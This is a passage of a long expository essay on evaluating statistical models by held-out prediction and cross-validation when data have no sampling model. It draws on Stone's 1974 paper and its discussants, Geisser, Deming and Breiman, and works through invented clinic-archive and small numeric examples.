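# Judging a Model by Held-Out Prediction When the Data Have No Sampling Model

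## Data that come without a sampling model

To judge a statistical model by held-out prediction, an analyst sets aside some of the cases in a data set, fits the model to the rest, and counts the errors it makes in predicting the cases set aside. The method is routine in machine learning, and analysts also use it on hospital files, administrative registers and the answers of volunteers. Nobody drew these data at random. Standard errors and significance tests start from a *sampling model*, a probability description of how the observed cases came to be in the data. For much of the data that people analyse, there is no such description, or only one that the analyst has made up. Prediction error is appealing here because an analyst can compute it without a sampling model.

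### Tickets in an urn

The simplest sampling model is an urn. Suppose it holds 50,000 tickets, one for each name on a list, and a fifth of the tickets carry a mark. Someone shakes the urn and takes out 400. Every set of 400 tickets has the same chance of coming out, and statisticians call the result a simple random sample. That one fact is enough to work out how far the share of marked tickets in a sample will typically lie from 20%. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, give the formula for the standard error of a mean:

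SE = √[(1 − n/N) · s²/n]

Here n is the sample size, N the population size and s² the sample variance. For the urn, s² is about 0.16 and the standard error is about 0.02, or two percentage points. The factor 1 − n/N, called the finite population correction, has little effect when the sample is a small fraction of the population. Sampling half the population reduces the standard error by 29.3%, and sampling all of it reduces the standard error to zero.

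The same urn can illustrate a p-value. Suppose 100 of the 400 tickets drawn are marked, which is 25%, and someone doubts that the urn's true share is 20%. The p-value is the proportion of all possible 400-ticket samples from a 20% urn that contain at least 100 marked tickets, which is less than one in a hundred. The *sampling distribution* is the full spread of results that the possible samples would give. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) defines it relative to a specified model of how the data arose, which includes the study design and the sampling method. Without the draw from the urn, we can still calculate a p-value, but there is no set of possible samples for it to describe.

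Vos (2025), in *Random Variables aren't Random*, objects to the usual talk of repeated draws and instead treats a p-value as the percentile of the observed sample among all possible samples. Nobody has to imagine repeating the study. This may well be the cleaner reading, and it fits the count of tickets above. But Vos still needs the urn, because only the physical randomisation that produced the data connects the percentile to an actual population. If that randomisation never took place, the percentile is a mathematical fact with no connection to a population.

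### An archive that nobody drew

The clinic archive is an invented example. Five clinics volunteer 2,000 records each, 10,000 in all, to a research group. The task is to predict whether a patient returns within 30 days. In the archive 20% do, so always predicting "no" is wrong for 20% of the records. Nobody picked the clinics from a list, and the patients are the people who happened to come.

Data like these are called *found data*. Joseph Hogan of Brown University used the phrase for electronic health records, as distinct from data collected on purpose, in a panel discussion in the National Academies' *Refining the Concept of Scientific Inference When Working with Big Data* (2017). The name is a little misleading, because data "are also made, not found", as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says. A clinic's files, for example, depend on its admission rules, billing codes and clerks' habits.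 "Found" need only mean that the data were available or volunteered, and that no known random procedure selected them.

Data without a sampling model are normal in much research. Sterba (2009), in *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations*, reports that 76% of the observational studies in the 2006 issues of four psychology journals used nonrandom samples. The blog post *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference* (2025) likewise says that most research relies on volunteers or on students who need course credit, rather than on people selected by a mathematically well-defined procedure.

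The standard error of the archive's 20% depends on what population the researcher takes the data to represent. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) goes through the options for a researcher with a sample of convenience. Its example is the residents of a shelter for abused women, but the same options apply to the archive. The researcher may treat the data as the entire population. The standard error is then zero, because n equals N, but the 20% return rate describes only these patients. Or the researcher may name a real population, such as every patient of every clinic in the region last year, and treat the archive as a random draw from it. The usual formula then gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. A researcher who can't name a real population may instead treat the archive as a random draw from all the patients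 that the same social processes could have produced, which also gives 0.4 points.

Berk and Freedman object to both ways of arriving at 0.4. Each depends on claims about the world that are easy to miss because the arithmetic is familiar. Those claims are false for the shelter because family violence varies by season, shelters differ in whom they admit, and staff who have had trouble with one resident grow reluctant to admit another like her. Berk and Freedman also remark, about the population that might have existed, that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

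Even a small violation of independence can make the textbook standard error much too small. Berk and Freedman simulate a probation office in which the chance that an officer cites an offender is 50% if the officer cited the previous one, and 10% otherwise. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the textbook standard error is 0.038, while the correct one is 0.058, about 50% larger. In a variant where the officer thinks back over the last four cases and follows the most similar, the correct figure is 0.062, but the correlation between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, so an analyst would probably never notice it. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012), the later version of the essay, recommends repeating the study rather than asking what would happen in principle if someone did.

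### Where the probability comes from

Any probability in an analysis needs a source. The source can be a design in which someone selected the cases with a random device, a model the analyst assumes, or a random number generator the analyst runs after the data are collected.

Sterba traces design-based inference to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Its probabilities are known because people set them, and they apply only to the list from which the sample was drawn. Random assignment of treatments works in much the same way. *From urn models to box models* recounts how Neyman in 1923 modeled the assignment of crop varieties to plots of land as drawing balls from an urn without replacement. The plots that receive a given variety are then a simple random sample of all the plots in the experiment.

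Sterba traces inference from an assumed model to Neyman's rival Ronald Fisher, who wanted a method that could be used where random sampling was not feasible. The analyst writes down an equation, such as y = β₀ + β₁x + ε, where y is the outcome, x is a known quantity and ε is an error. The y-values in a nonrandom sample are fixed numbers until the analyst adds the assumption that the errors are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. This assumption makes the y-values random. The population is then hypothetical and infinite, consisting of all the values the equation could generate. According to Sterba, the analyst is also assuming that the data do not differ in any way that matters from what simple random sampling would have produced.

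One defense of assumed models is that randomness is usually a stand-in for ignorance. *Rethinking how randomness is taught in K-12 statistics subjects* (2026) makes this argument: with enough information nothing would be random, and the chosen model can be useful even though it is almost certainly wrong. This seems right, but whether a wrong model is useful depends on how it is wrong, and ignoring clustering is a serious error. In Sterba's simulation, cases from the same group have a leftover correlation of 0.15, and ignoring the groups makes the standard errors 55 to 57% too small.

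The large number of patients in each clinic makes the problem worse. Suppose the correlation between two patients of the same clinic in whether they return is only 0.01. The variance of the overall percentage then grows by a factor of 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21, and the standard error rises from 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Even this correction assumes that the five clinics were drawn at random from a larger set.

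Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. and can often replace it. Cases are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally probable. Suppose an urn holds ten tickets, two of them marked, and you draw two without replacement. "Marked, then unmarked" has probability 2/10 × 8/9, which equals the probability of "unmarked, then marked", 8/10 × 2/9. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but they are not independent, since a marked ticket on the first draw lowers the chance of another from 2/10 to 1/9. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, but this example shows that the converse is false. For the archive, exchangeability would mean that shuffling records between clinics and between months leaves the data equally probable. That is hard to believe if one clinic treats mainly students and another mainly pensioners.

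The result of a reshuffling test can depend heavily on whether the test uses a randomisation that happened or an exchangeability that the analyst assumes. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reanalyse a trial in which six wards of a Melbourne hospital lost their weekend allied health services, one ward a month, in a randomised order. To test whether patients stayed longer as a result, they reshuffled the order of the wards many times and checked how often chance alone gave a difference as large as the real one. Using the raw difference in the logarithm of length of stay, they got a p-value of 0.083 and a 90% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.72. When they used the same algorithm to reshuffle the months of admission instead, the p-value rounded to zero and the interval shrank to between 0.13 and 0.24. That extra precision came from an assumption, because nobody had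 randomised the months, and patients with seasonal illnesses are not exchangeable across them. Zhang and Zhao raise the same doubt about reshuffling the wards that patients visited, because the wards had different specialties. The effect may still be real, since the test on the true randomisation gave a p-value of 0.004 after adjustment for ward.

Zhang and Zhao also list randomness that the analyst introduces. A *random split* of the archive is one example. The analyst uses a random number generator to choose 2,000 of the 10,000 records for testing. The probabilities are beyond dispute because every set of 2,000 records has the same chance of being chosen. This is like drawing tickets from an urn that holds one ticket for each of the 10,000 records, so a score based on these probabilities applies primarily to those records.

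### What sampling and assignment permit

Statisticians use *scope of inference* to mean the cases, times, places and kinds of claim to which a conclusion may extend. The textbook chapter *Drawing statistical conclusions* reduces it to two questions, whether the results are evidence of a cause and whether they generalise to a population. According to the course text *Random Assignment and Causal Inferences*, generalisation depends on how the researcher selected participants from the population, and causation on how the researcher assigned them to the treatment or control group. Each step can be random or not, which gives four designs.

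| | Random sampling from a population | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Random assignment to treatments** | Causal conclusions that extend to the population | Causal conclusions about the cases in the study |
| **No random assignment** | Conclusions about the population, but not about causes | Neither kind follows from the design |

Found data belong in the bottom right cell. If patients in the archive who got a follow-up call returned less often than the others, the design would give no reason to attribute the difference to the call or to expect the same pattern in a sixth clinic.

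The empty cell means that randomisation guarantees nothing there. Researchers can still draw conclusions from such data, but they have to supply the argument. Pescott, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a unified approach to formal "risk of bias" assessments*, describe this as a burden of proof. A causal claim needs reasoning from outside statistics that rules out other possible causes. A descriptive claim about a wider population needs information about how the cases got into the sample, or about what the sample is like. The table has no separate place for prediction, and Pescott and colleagues also set purely predictive claims aside, though they suspect that such claims would benefit from the same scrutiny.

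### The box and the machine

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality, drew a distinction that cuts across the categories in the table. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, retell his example from 1942. A machine makes bolts, and workers pack them in boxes of 100. The owner may ask how many bolts in a given box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. The question about the box involves no probability, because the box is a *finite population*, a definite set of countable things, and the number of defective bolts in it is fixed even if nobody knows it. The question about the machine also concerns bolts that do not exist yet. To answer it, Puts and colleagues treat each bolt as an independent draw from the same probability distribution, which they say is a modelling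 assumption.

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, calls a study *enumerative* if it leads to action on the material at hand, such as the price to pay for a shipload of ore. A study is *analytic* if it leads to action on the process that produced the material, such as the choice of a drug for future patients. A simple test distinguishes them: a 100% sample would answer an enumerative question, apart from errors of measurement, but would still be inconclusive for an analytic one.

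The archive is a 100% sample of its own patients, so a simple count shows that 2,000 of them returned. Even with every record, that count can't tell us how many will return next year or at another clinic. Random sampling would not have solved this problem, because a perfect random draw from all of last year's patients would still be a sample from last year. Deming holds that no statistical method extrapolates to other patients or to conditions outside the range of the study, and that only knowledge of the subject can justify going further. One of his examples is a railway that hauled iron ore pellets. Two years of tests found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight per car. The result was useful because the engineers and accountants were confident that about the same correlation would hold in the following years, and they could not have gotten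 that confidence from statistical theory.

This is severe, but Deming does not dismiss data from convenient places. Much scientific knowledge came from such places, including clinics and hospitals. If researchers randomise two treatments among the patients of one clinic, a substantial difference shows that the treatments differ, at least there, even if no doctor will ever treat such patients again. This case is in the top right cell of the table, whereas the archive lacks even randomised treatments.

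### Losses and folds

According to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Evaluating Statistical Models* (2011), "It's hard to be wrong about a summary", because a summary describes only the data that went into it. A prediction can be wrong, and its *loss* measures how wrong. If the true value is y and the prediction is m, the loss might be the squared error (y − m)² or the absolute error |y − m|. For yes-or-no outcomes, the loss is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers.

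The cases used for fitting are the *training* cases, and those kept back for scoring are the *test* cases. The average loss over the training cases makes the model look better than it is, because the model was adjusted to fit those cases. Splitting the data once avoids this, but after an even split only half of the cases contribute to the score, which makes it noisy. *Cross-validation* makes fuller use of the data. In the k-fold version, the analyst divides the cases at random into k equal parts, or folds, with k usually 5 or 10. The analyst keeps one fold back, fits the model to the other k − 1, predicts the fold kept back and records the losses. The analyst repeats this for each fold, so that every case is a test case exactly once. The cross-validated score is the average of all the losses.

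Suppose five patients (also invented) waited 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 days for an appointment. A very simple model predicts each wait as the mean of the training cases, and the loss is the absolute error. With k = 5, each fold holds one patient, which is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

| Test case | Training cases | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 4, 5, 10 | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 10 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
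| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 10 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 4, 10 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |

The losses add up to 12.5, so the cross-validated score is 2.5 days. Fitting and scoring on all five patients at once gives a mean of 5, losses of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 5, and an average loss of 2.0 days. The patient who waited ten days accounts for half of the gap, because that wait pulls the mean towards itself when the patient is included in the fit but has no effect on the mean when the patient is held out. The calculation does not require the five patients to be a random sample from any population.

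Splitting the archive into five folds puts 2,000 records in each. The analyst fits the model five times, each time to 8,000 records, and gets 10,000 losses of 0 or 1. Their average can be compared with 0.20, the average loss of the rule that always answers "no". If the folds are random, each has about 400 records from every clinic. The analyst could also make each clinic a fold. The folds would still hold 2,000 records each, but the model would have to predict outcomes for patients from a clinic whose records were not used to fit it.

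The best test set would be a random sample of the patients of interest. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on inference from unstructured data, calls random validation samples the gold standard but acknowledges that creating a good one is often impossible. The research group with the archive can't create one because, however it divides the records, they all come from the five clinics that volunteered.

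## The case for judging an analysis by its predictions

*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) presents a method for choosing and judging predictions without first writing down a probability model. Such a method is useful to researchers whose archive was not drawn as a sample from a larger population.

Held-out testing predates Stone. In 1931 the educational researcher Larson split a data set at random to see how much worse a regression did on the part it had not been fitted to. In 1968 Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey described leaving out one case at a time, which they said "squeezes the data almost dry". These earlier authors mainly used held-out cases to judge a predictor they had already built, while Stone also used them to choose the predictor.

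### A prescription succeeds or fails

Stone starts from a *prescription*, a class of predictors from which the data will select one:

ŷ = ŷ(x; α, S)

Here S is the data set, x is what the analyst knows about a new case, and α is a number, or several numbers, still to be chosen. For the clinic archive, a prescription might mix each clinic's own return rate with the rate for all five clinics together:

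prediction = α × (overall rate) + (1 − α) × (the clinic's own rate)

With α = 0 the analyst trusts each clinic's own figure, and with α = 1 the analyst ignores the differences between clinics.

A conventional model describes how the data arose, so it can be true or false. Stone writes that a prescription is "neither true nor false" but succeeds or fails, and using one doesn't require assuming that α has a true value. Stone compares the statistician to a doctor, who prescribes after considering the patient and then watches for side effects.

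Stone tried the mixing rule on baseball players, using 45 turns at bat for each player to predict the player's batting average over the rest of the season. Cross-validation put a weight of 0.877 on the overall average. Stone's method did not use probability theory, but its squared errors added up to 0.0121, compared with 0.0146 for a well-known estimator derived from that theory. The simplest rule, which the statistician Robin Plackett had sceptically proposed, was to predict the overall average for every player, and it did slightly better than Stone's method, with a total of 0.0120.

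### Choosing and assessing with three numbers

One of Stone's smallest examples shows the whole method. The task is to predict a new value from a list of earlier ones, and the prediction is α times their mean. An α below 1 shrinks the prediction towards zero, which makes sense only if zero is a plausible value.

Take the invented data 1, 2 and 3, with squared error as the loss. Fitting and scoring on all three values gives α = 1, the ordinary mean of 2, and an average loss of 0.67. Now leave out one value at a time. The means of the remaining pairs are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, so the average loss is

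[(1 − 2.5α)² + (2 − 2α)² + (3 − 1.5α)²] / 3 = (14 − 22α + 12.5α²) / 3

The leave-one-out score is smallest at α = 22/25 = 0.88, where it is 1.44, compared with 1.50 for the plain mean. The analyst then multiplies the mean of all three values by 0.88 and predicts 1.76.

Stone gives the general solution for n values with mean ȳ and variance s²:

α = (t² − 1) / (t² + 1/(n − 1)), where t² = nȳ²/s²

In the example, t² is 12, which again gives 11/12.5 = 0.88. The further the mean is from zero relative to the scatter, the closer α is to 1. If t² is 1 or less, Stone's version that rules out negative multipliers predicts zero. Here t is the familiar t-test statistic, used only to summarise three numbers, without any assumption about where they came from.

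The score of 1.44 makes the shrunken mean look better than it should, because the analyst used all three values to choose 0.88. To assess the choice fairly, Stone repeats the entire procedure with each value held out in turn. When 1 is held out, for example, the analyst chooses α by predicting 2 from 3 and 3 from 2.

| Value held out | Mean of the other two | α chosen from those two | Prediction | Squared error | Squared error of plain mean |
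|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.31 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The average is 1.86 for the shrunken mean and still 1.50 for the plain mean, which had no α to choose, so the ranking reverses. Three numbers are too few to tell whether shrinking is a good idea in general, but the reversal shows that the score used to pick a winner is a poor guide to how well the winner will predict.

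The same gap appears in Stone's analysis of 27 Earth satellites. Physicists use the satellites' orbits to estimate a series of coefficients that describe the shape of the Earth's gravitational field, and they must decide how many coefficients to keep. Stone chose eight by cross-validation, with a score of 1.17. When he repeated the choice with each satellite held out in turn, the score rose to 1.63. King-Hele and Cook, the scientists who had collected the data, had also settled on eight, after comparing alternatives by judgement. Stone points out that nobody can compute a comparable score for their choice, because that would mean turning them into "a memoryless machine" and giving it 27 data sets, each with one satellite missing. The same problem arises whenever an analyst studies all the data before deciding what to fit.

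Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought sounded overconfident.

### Geisser's complaint about parameters

Seymour Geisser of the University of Minnesota independently invented the method at the same time, according to Christensen and Johnson (2008). He called it *predictive sample reuse*. *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (Geisser, 1975) sorts methods of prediction by how much they assume. "High structure" methods need a sampling distribution and a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed about the unknowns before seeing the data. Methods of intermediate structure need only the sampling distribution. Predictive sample reuse is for "low structure" problems, in which the analyst has to predict but finds it difficult or impossible to identify a sampling distribution, as is the case with the archive.

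Geisser's main complaint is that statisticians spend most of their effort on parameters, by which he means parts of a model that nobody could observe even in principle. If the equation y = β₀ + β₁x + ε is only a convenient fiction, no observation can show that an estimate of β₁ is bad. A client can, however, privately test the statistician's predictions by withholding a random part of the data. Geisser suspects that statisticians like parameters partly because parameters spare them the embarrassment of being shown wrong.

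His definition of a parameter is narrow. It excludes the speed of light, which people can measure, and the total of a finite population, because someone could observe the members not yet seen. On this view, using 400 tickets drawn from an urn to estimate its share of marked tickets is a prediction about the tickets still inside.

In Geisser's small example, the prediction αȳ + (1 − α)g combines the sample mean ȳ with a prior guess g. Leave-one-out gives Stone's formula for α again, with t² now equal to n(ȳ − g)²/s². For the data 1, 2 and 3 and a guess of 1, t² is 3, α is 0.57 and the prediction is 1.57. With a guess of 2.5, t² is 0.75, α is 0 and the prediction is the guess itself. This happens whenever the mean lies within s/√n of the guess.

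Geisser also reached almost the same rule from the opposite direction, starting with a full probability model for survival times. He took the form of the predictor from the model and used predictive sample reuse to set the weight. The two rules differ slightly in a small sample, and the difference vanishes as the sample grows. A predictor can therefore come from a model without depending on that model being true. Statisticians disputed this point, among others, when they discussed Stone's paper.

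### Objections at the Royal Statistical Society

Stone's paper had 13 discussants, according to *A little more than half a century ago* (UCL Department of Statistical Science, 2024). George Barnard of the University of Essex opened by calling sample splitting one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics. He was less happy with the suggestion that cross-validation might suit data that arrive "without a pedigree". The correct thing to do with such data, he said, "is to send the mongrels back". He said an analyst who keeps them should find whatever pedigree they can and fit a wide range of plausible models.

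Stone does not answer this in his printed reply. Barnard's first piece of advice is often impossible to follow, since nobody can collect last year's patients again. The second is still good. The research group can ask each clinic about its admission rules and billing codes, and the answers may matter more than knowing the prediction error to another decimal place.

Barnard also noticed that Stone's diagram of conventional statistics led on to future data, while his diagram of cross-validation did not. Barnard considered the possibility of further observations the basis of all science. Stone replied that he had left out the box for future data because his method depended on it less, and that he did not mean to deny its "obvious retrospective value". Barnard's argument seems stronger. Stone himself quoted the statistician Francis Anscombe in his paper, who held that only independent observations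 can really validate an analysis. Ronald Hocking, who liked the method, told the meeting that cross-validation "only simulates validation", and that predictors chosen this way fairly often do badly on independent data.

Barnard also objected that cross-validation takes the form of the answer as given, when the analyst may have picked the wrong form. Suppose a clinic can telephone some of its patients after they leave. It wants to know that one patient has a 40% chance of returning and another a 5% chance, but a yes-or-no rule predicts "no" for both. The analyst can switch to a loss that scores probabilities, but cannot learn from any held-out score for the yes-or-no rule that the clinic needed probabilities. The objection is still valid, and Stone did not reply to it.

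Frank Downton compared Stone to Uri Geller, a performer then in the news for bending metal without touching it. He complained that prescriptions that looked equivalent gave different answers. The prescription α × mean leads to the shrunken mean, but the more general α₁ + α₂ × mean leads back to the plain mean.

The data 1, 2 and 3 show how strange this is. With α₁ = 6 and α₂ = −2, the three held-out predictions are 6 − 5 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2 and 6 − 3 = 3. All three are exact, so the leave-one-out score is zero. Applied to the mean of all three values, the rule gives 6 − 4 = 2, which is the plain mean. The rule's score rises to 1.50 when α₁ and α₂ are chosen afresh for each held-out value. The original predictions are exact because each held-out value equals the total minus the sum of the other two, and the analyst has set α₁ equal to the total.

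Stone found the example reassuring because an odd prescription had led to a sensible estimate, with cross-validation acting as a "guardian angel". He admitted that the method "runs amok" in a further example from Downton, but said that any statistical principles would have ruled out the prescription used there from the start. This is a large concession, because those principles have to come from somewhere other than cross-validation.

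Downton suspected that the candidate rules came from sampling theory, which he called "alien folklore" in Stone's hands, because he saw no other reason to think of using the sample mean. Barnard agreed that nobody would take shrinkage seriously without the earlier theoretical reasons for it. But the origin of a rule has no effect on its errors, so a rule borrowed from sampling theory can predict well in the archive even though nobody sampled the archive. Part of the objection still holds, because cross-validation compares only the candidates somebody thought to include, and a low score for the best of them is no evidence that a much better one doesn't exist.

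### What the pilot plant data showed

David Cox of Imperial College asked how often an analyst can do without parameters, or without the hypothetical future observations from the same random system that are equivalent to them. The best test of this was a pilot-plant experiment that Stone had reanalysed. The experimenters set each of five factors, A to E, at a high or low level and ran all 32 combinations once. Stone compared four predictors. The simplest used only the overall average, and the others successively added the separate effect of each factor, the interactions between pairs of factors, and the interactions between triples.

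| Predictor | Coefficients fitted | Ordinary mean square error | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Separate effects | 6 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Adding pairs | 16 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Adding triples | 26 | 2.7 | 14.4 |

In a balanced experiment like this one, the leave-one-out score is the ordinary mean square error multiplied by n/(n − p), where n is the number of runs and p the number of coefficients. The multiplier is 32/26 for the separate effects and 32/6 for the most elaborate predictor, so the last column rises while the one before it falls.

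Cross-validation therefore picked the separate effects. But the conventional analysis had found a significant interaction between A, D and E, the three factors with the largest separate effects. Barnard, Cox and Anthony Atkinson thought this pattern worth attention. Cox pointed out that six of the eight averages for the combinations of A, D and E were about equal and the other two differed from them, which an engineer would want to know.

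Stone conceded that cross-validation "should not set itself up as a theory of inference" and should replace inference only in some of its predictive uses. His result meant only that someone who had to use one of those four predictors would do best to ignore the interaction.

He then tried a new prescription, which used the data to choose any subset of the factors together with their interactions. The chosen subset was A, D and E, with a score of 5.1. Stone noted that the minimum over 32 subsets should be expected to be lower than the minimum over four predictors, so the low score does not by itself support the critics. A fair comparison would have repeated each choice with every run held out in turn, but nobody had yet written a program to do this.

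The example shows that the model that predicts best may not be the true one. Suppose the interaction between A, D and E is real. A predictor that includes all the three-way interactions has to estimate this one and nine others from only 32 runs. The errors in those estimates can increase the prediction error by more than including the real effect reduces it. When that happens, the predictor that leaves out the effect predicts better, even though it is wrong about the plant.

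Among the other discussants, Philip Dawid calculated what the score estimates if the cases are a random sample, and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen asked how to grade it. A. G. Baker of Unilever worried about the cost of computing. Stone answered that computing was getting cheaper, and this is the only one of the objections that no longer applies.

### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) criticized his own profession and argued for judging models by how well they predict. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the "data modeling" culture assume an equation with random noise for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, estimate its parameters, and check the fit with standard tests. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modeling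 culture. He cited Stone as an important early advocate of cross-validation.

Breiman argues that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly. The usual tests often don't detect this problem. He once simulated a regression with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Prediction on held-out cases is a harder test. In one of his consulting projects, analysts tried to forecast the next day's ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. They fitted their equations to five years of data and tested them on the following two. The false alarm rate was too high, and the project failed.

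Breiman's best example is a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, had a held-out error of 17.4%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an error of 12.3%. Medical researchers commonly use logistic regression to judge which variables matter. Here it predicted barely better than a rule that uses no variables, so there was little reason to trust it for that purpose.

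None of this removes the need for a sampling model. Breiman says that the theory behind algorithmic modeling makes one assumption, that the data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution. He gave up the equation linking inputs to outcomes but kept the assumption about how cases entered the data, which is the one in doubt for the clinic archive. A random forest makes fewer assumptions than logistic regression about why patients return, but it doesn't help explain how these five clinics represent any others.

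### Many good predictors

Breiman also points out that it is hard to learn the mechanism from the best predictor, because models that use quite different variables can predict almost equally well. An analyst choosing five of 30 input variables for a regression has about 140,000 possible sets, and Breiman says that many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events.

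In the hepatitis data, for example, Breiman's forest singled out two variables, 12 and 17. Using either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated. A doctor who only wants a prediction can record either one. If the doctor wants to treat the patient by changing one of them, the choice could matter a great deal, but their equal error rates don't show which to change.

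Breiman claims that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism. It is reasonable to distrust a model that can hardly beat a trivial rule, since it has not captured much. But accuracy does not guarantee reliable information about the mechanism, because two equally accurate models can disagree about which variables matter.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, described a case where statistical significance was a poor guide to prediction. He built a scorecard with 162 weights, only one of which was significant at the 5% level. It outperformed a smaller, more traditional scorecard on the usual test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. The later samples are the kind of evidence Barnard had asked for in 1973. Hoadley said such samples are rare, and warned that a test sample is usually drawn at random from the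 current population, whereas the lender cares about the future one.

### What the critics of prediction still have right

Bradley Efron of Stanford University thought that Breiman exaggerated the contrast between the cultures. If drug A did better than drug B in 20 patients, a significance test addresses whether it would still do better in all possible patients, which is also a prediction. This weakens Geisser's complaint too, because many parameters have consequences that a later study can contradict. Efron added that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office can use any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes. Looking back after 20 years, Kass similarly concludes in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman mischaracterised science as a whole by focusing on one component, prediction, and putting explanation second.

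The objection that has lasted best came from Cox, who wrote that much prediction concerns conditions quite different from those in the data. One of his examples was the effect on cancer rates in the United States of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Every case an analyst could hold out would come from a country that had not made the cut. Breiman replied, "I agree," and said that in such cases it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He still did not accept Cox's wider preference for data models.

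Judea Pearl (2020) writes in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* that when Breiman's paper first appeared, he thought Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, which Pearl calls causal. But the paper did not explicitly use the word "cause", and Pearl was unhappy with its emphasis on prediction. The distinction matters for the archive's follow-up calls. Data on the calls can help a model predict returns if the calls prevented some of them, but also if the clinics just phoned their healthier patients.

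Prediction error can also miss an improvement that matters. Gelman and O'Rourke (2013), in *Convincing Evidence*, list cross-validation among eight kinds of evidence for a statistical method and say that none is enough alone. Gelman had used opinion polls to estimate how different groups of white Americans voted in 2008, and published the results as maps. A political blogger noticed that some of the numbers made no sense. Gelman and a student spent months improving the model, and produced better maps and a better method. Gelman doubts that these improvements would have changed the mean squared error of prediction.

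An average over all cases can easily hide a change of this kind. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients in the archive have a rare condition, and a new model cuts the error rate among them from 40% to 20%. The new model makes 40 fewer mistakes, but the overall error rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

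## What a held-out score measures when only the split is random

A held-out score is an average of losses on particular cases. Before putting a margin of error on it, an analyst has to know what the score estimates and what is random about it. In textbooks, a sampling model usually specifies both. The clinic archive has no sampling model, but an analyst who splits it with a random number generator knows that the split is random. Much of the arithmetic is the same as under a sampling model, but the conclusions are about the archive rather than a wider population.

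### Dawid's calculation

Philip Dawid worked out the standard answer in the discussion of Stone's paper. He assumed that past and future cases are all drawn at random from one unknown distribution. The *risk* of a fitted predictor is its average loss over endless new cases from that distribution. The *average risk*, rₙ, is the mean of this risk over all the training samples of size n that the distribution could produce, so it describes the fitting method rather than any one fitted model.

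Dawid showed that the leave-one-out score is an unbiased estimate of rₙ₋₁, the average risk with n − 1 training cases. If the analyst leaves out one case, the other n − 1 are a random sample, and the omitted case is a fresh draw not used in the fit. Its expected loss is therefore rₙ₋₁. The score is an average of n such losses, so it has the same expected value.

The simplest example is predicting a new value by the mean of n old ones, with squared error as the loss. If the distribution has variance σ², the average risk is

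rₙ = σ²(1 + 1/n)

The average risk is σ² from the new value's own scatter plus σ²/n from the error in the estimated mean, which comes to 1.10σ² with ten cases. The leave-one-out score averages 1.11σ², slightly too high because each prediction uses nine cases instead of ten. Fitting and scoring on the same ten cases gives 0.90σ² on average, which is too low by a much larger amount.

An unbiased score can still be far off in a single study. Dawid had "a worrying feeling" that the variance of the leave-one-out score might not shrink to zero as the sample grows. He also saw no simple justification for using cross-validation on the pilot-plant experiment, because his calculation assumes that the factor settings arose by chance, and the experimenters had chosen them.

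The analysis is easier when the analyst fixes the model first and then tests it on n fresh cases. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ score + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

and the same margin works in the other direction. With 300 test cases and a 2.5% chance of failure on each side, the margin is 7.8 percentage points. It is wide because it allows for the worst possible variance. The word "fixed" is essential here. If the analyst tries 50 models on the same test cases and keeps the best, the inequality in this form does not hold for the winner.

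### The model in hand and the average model

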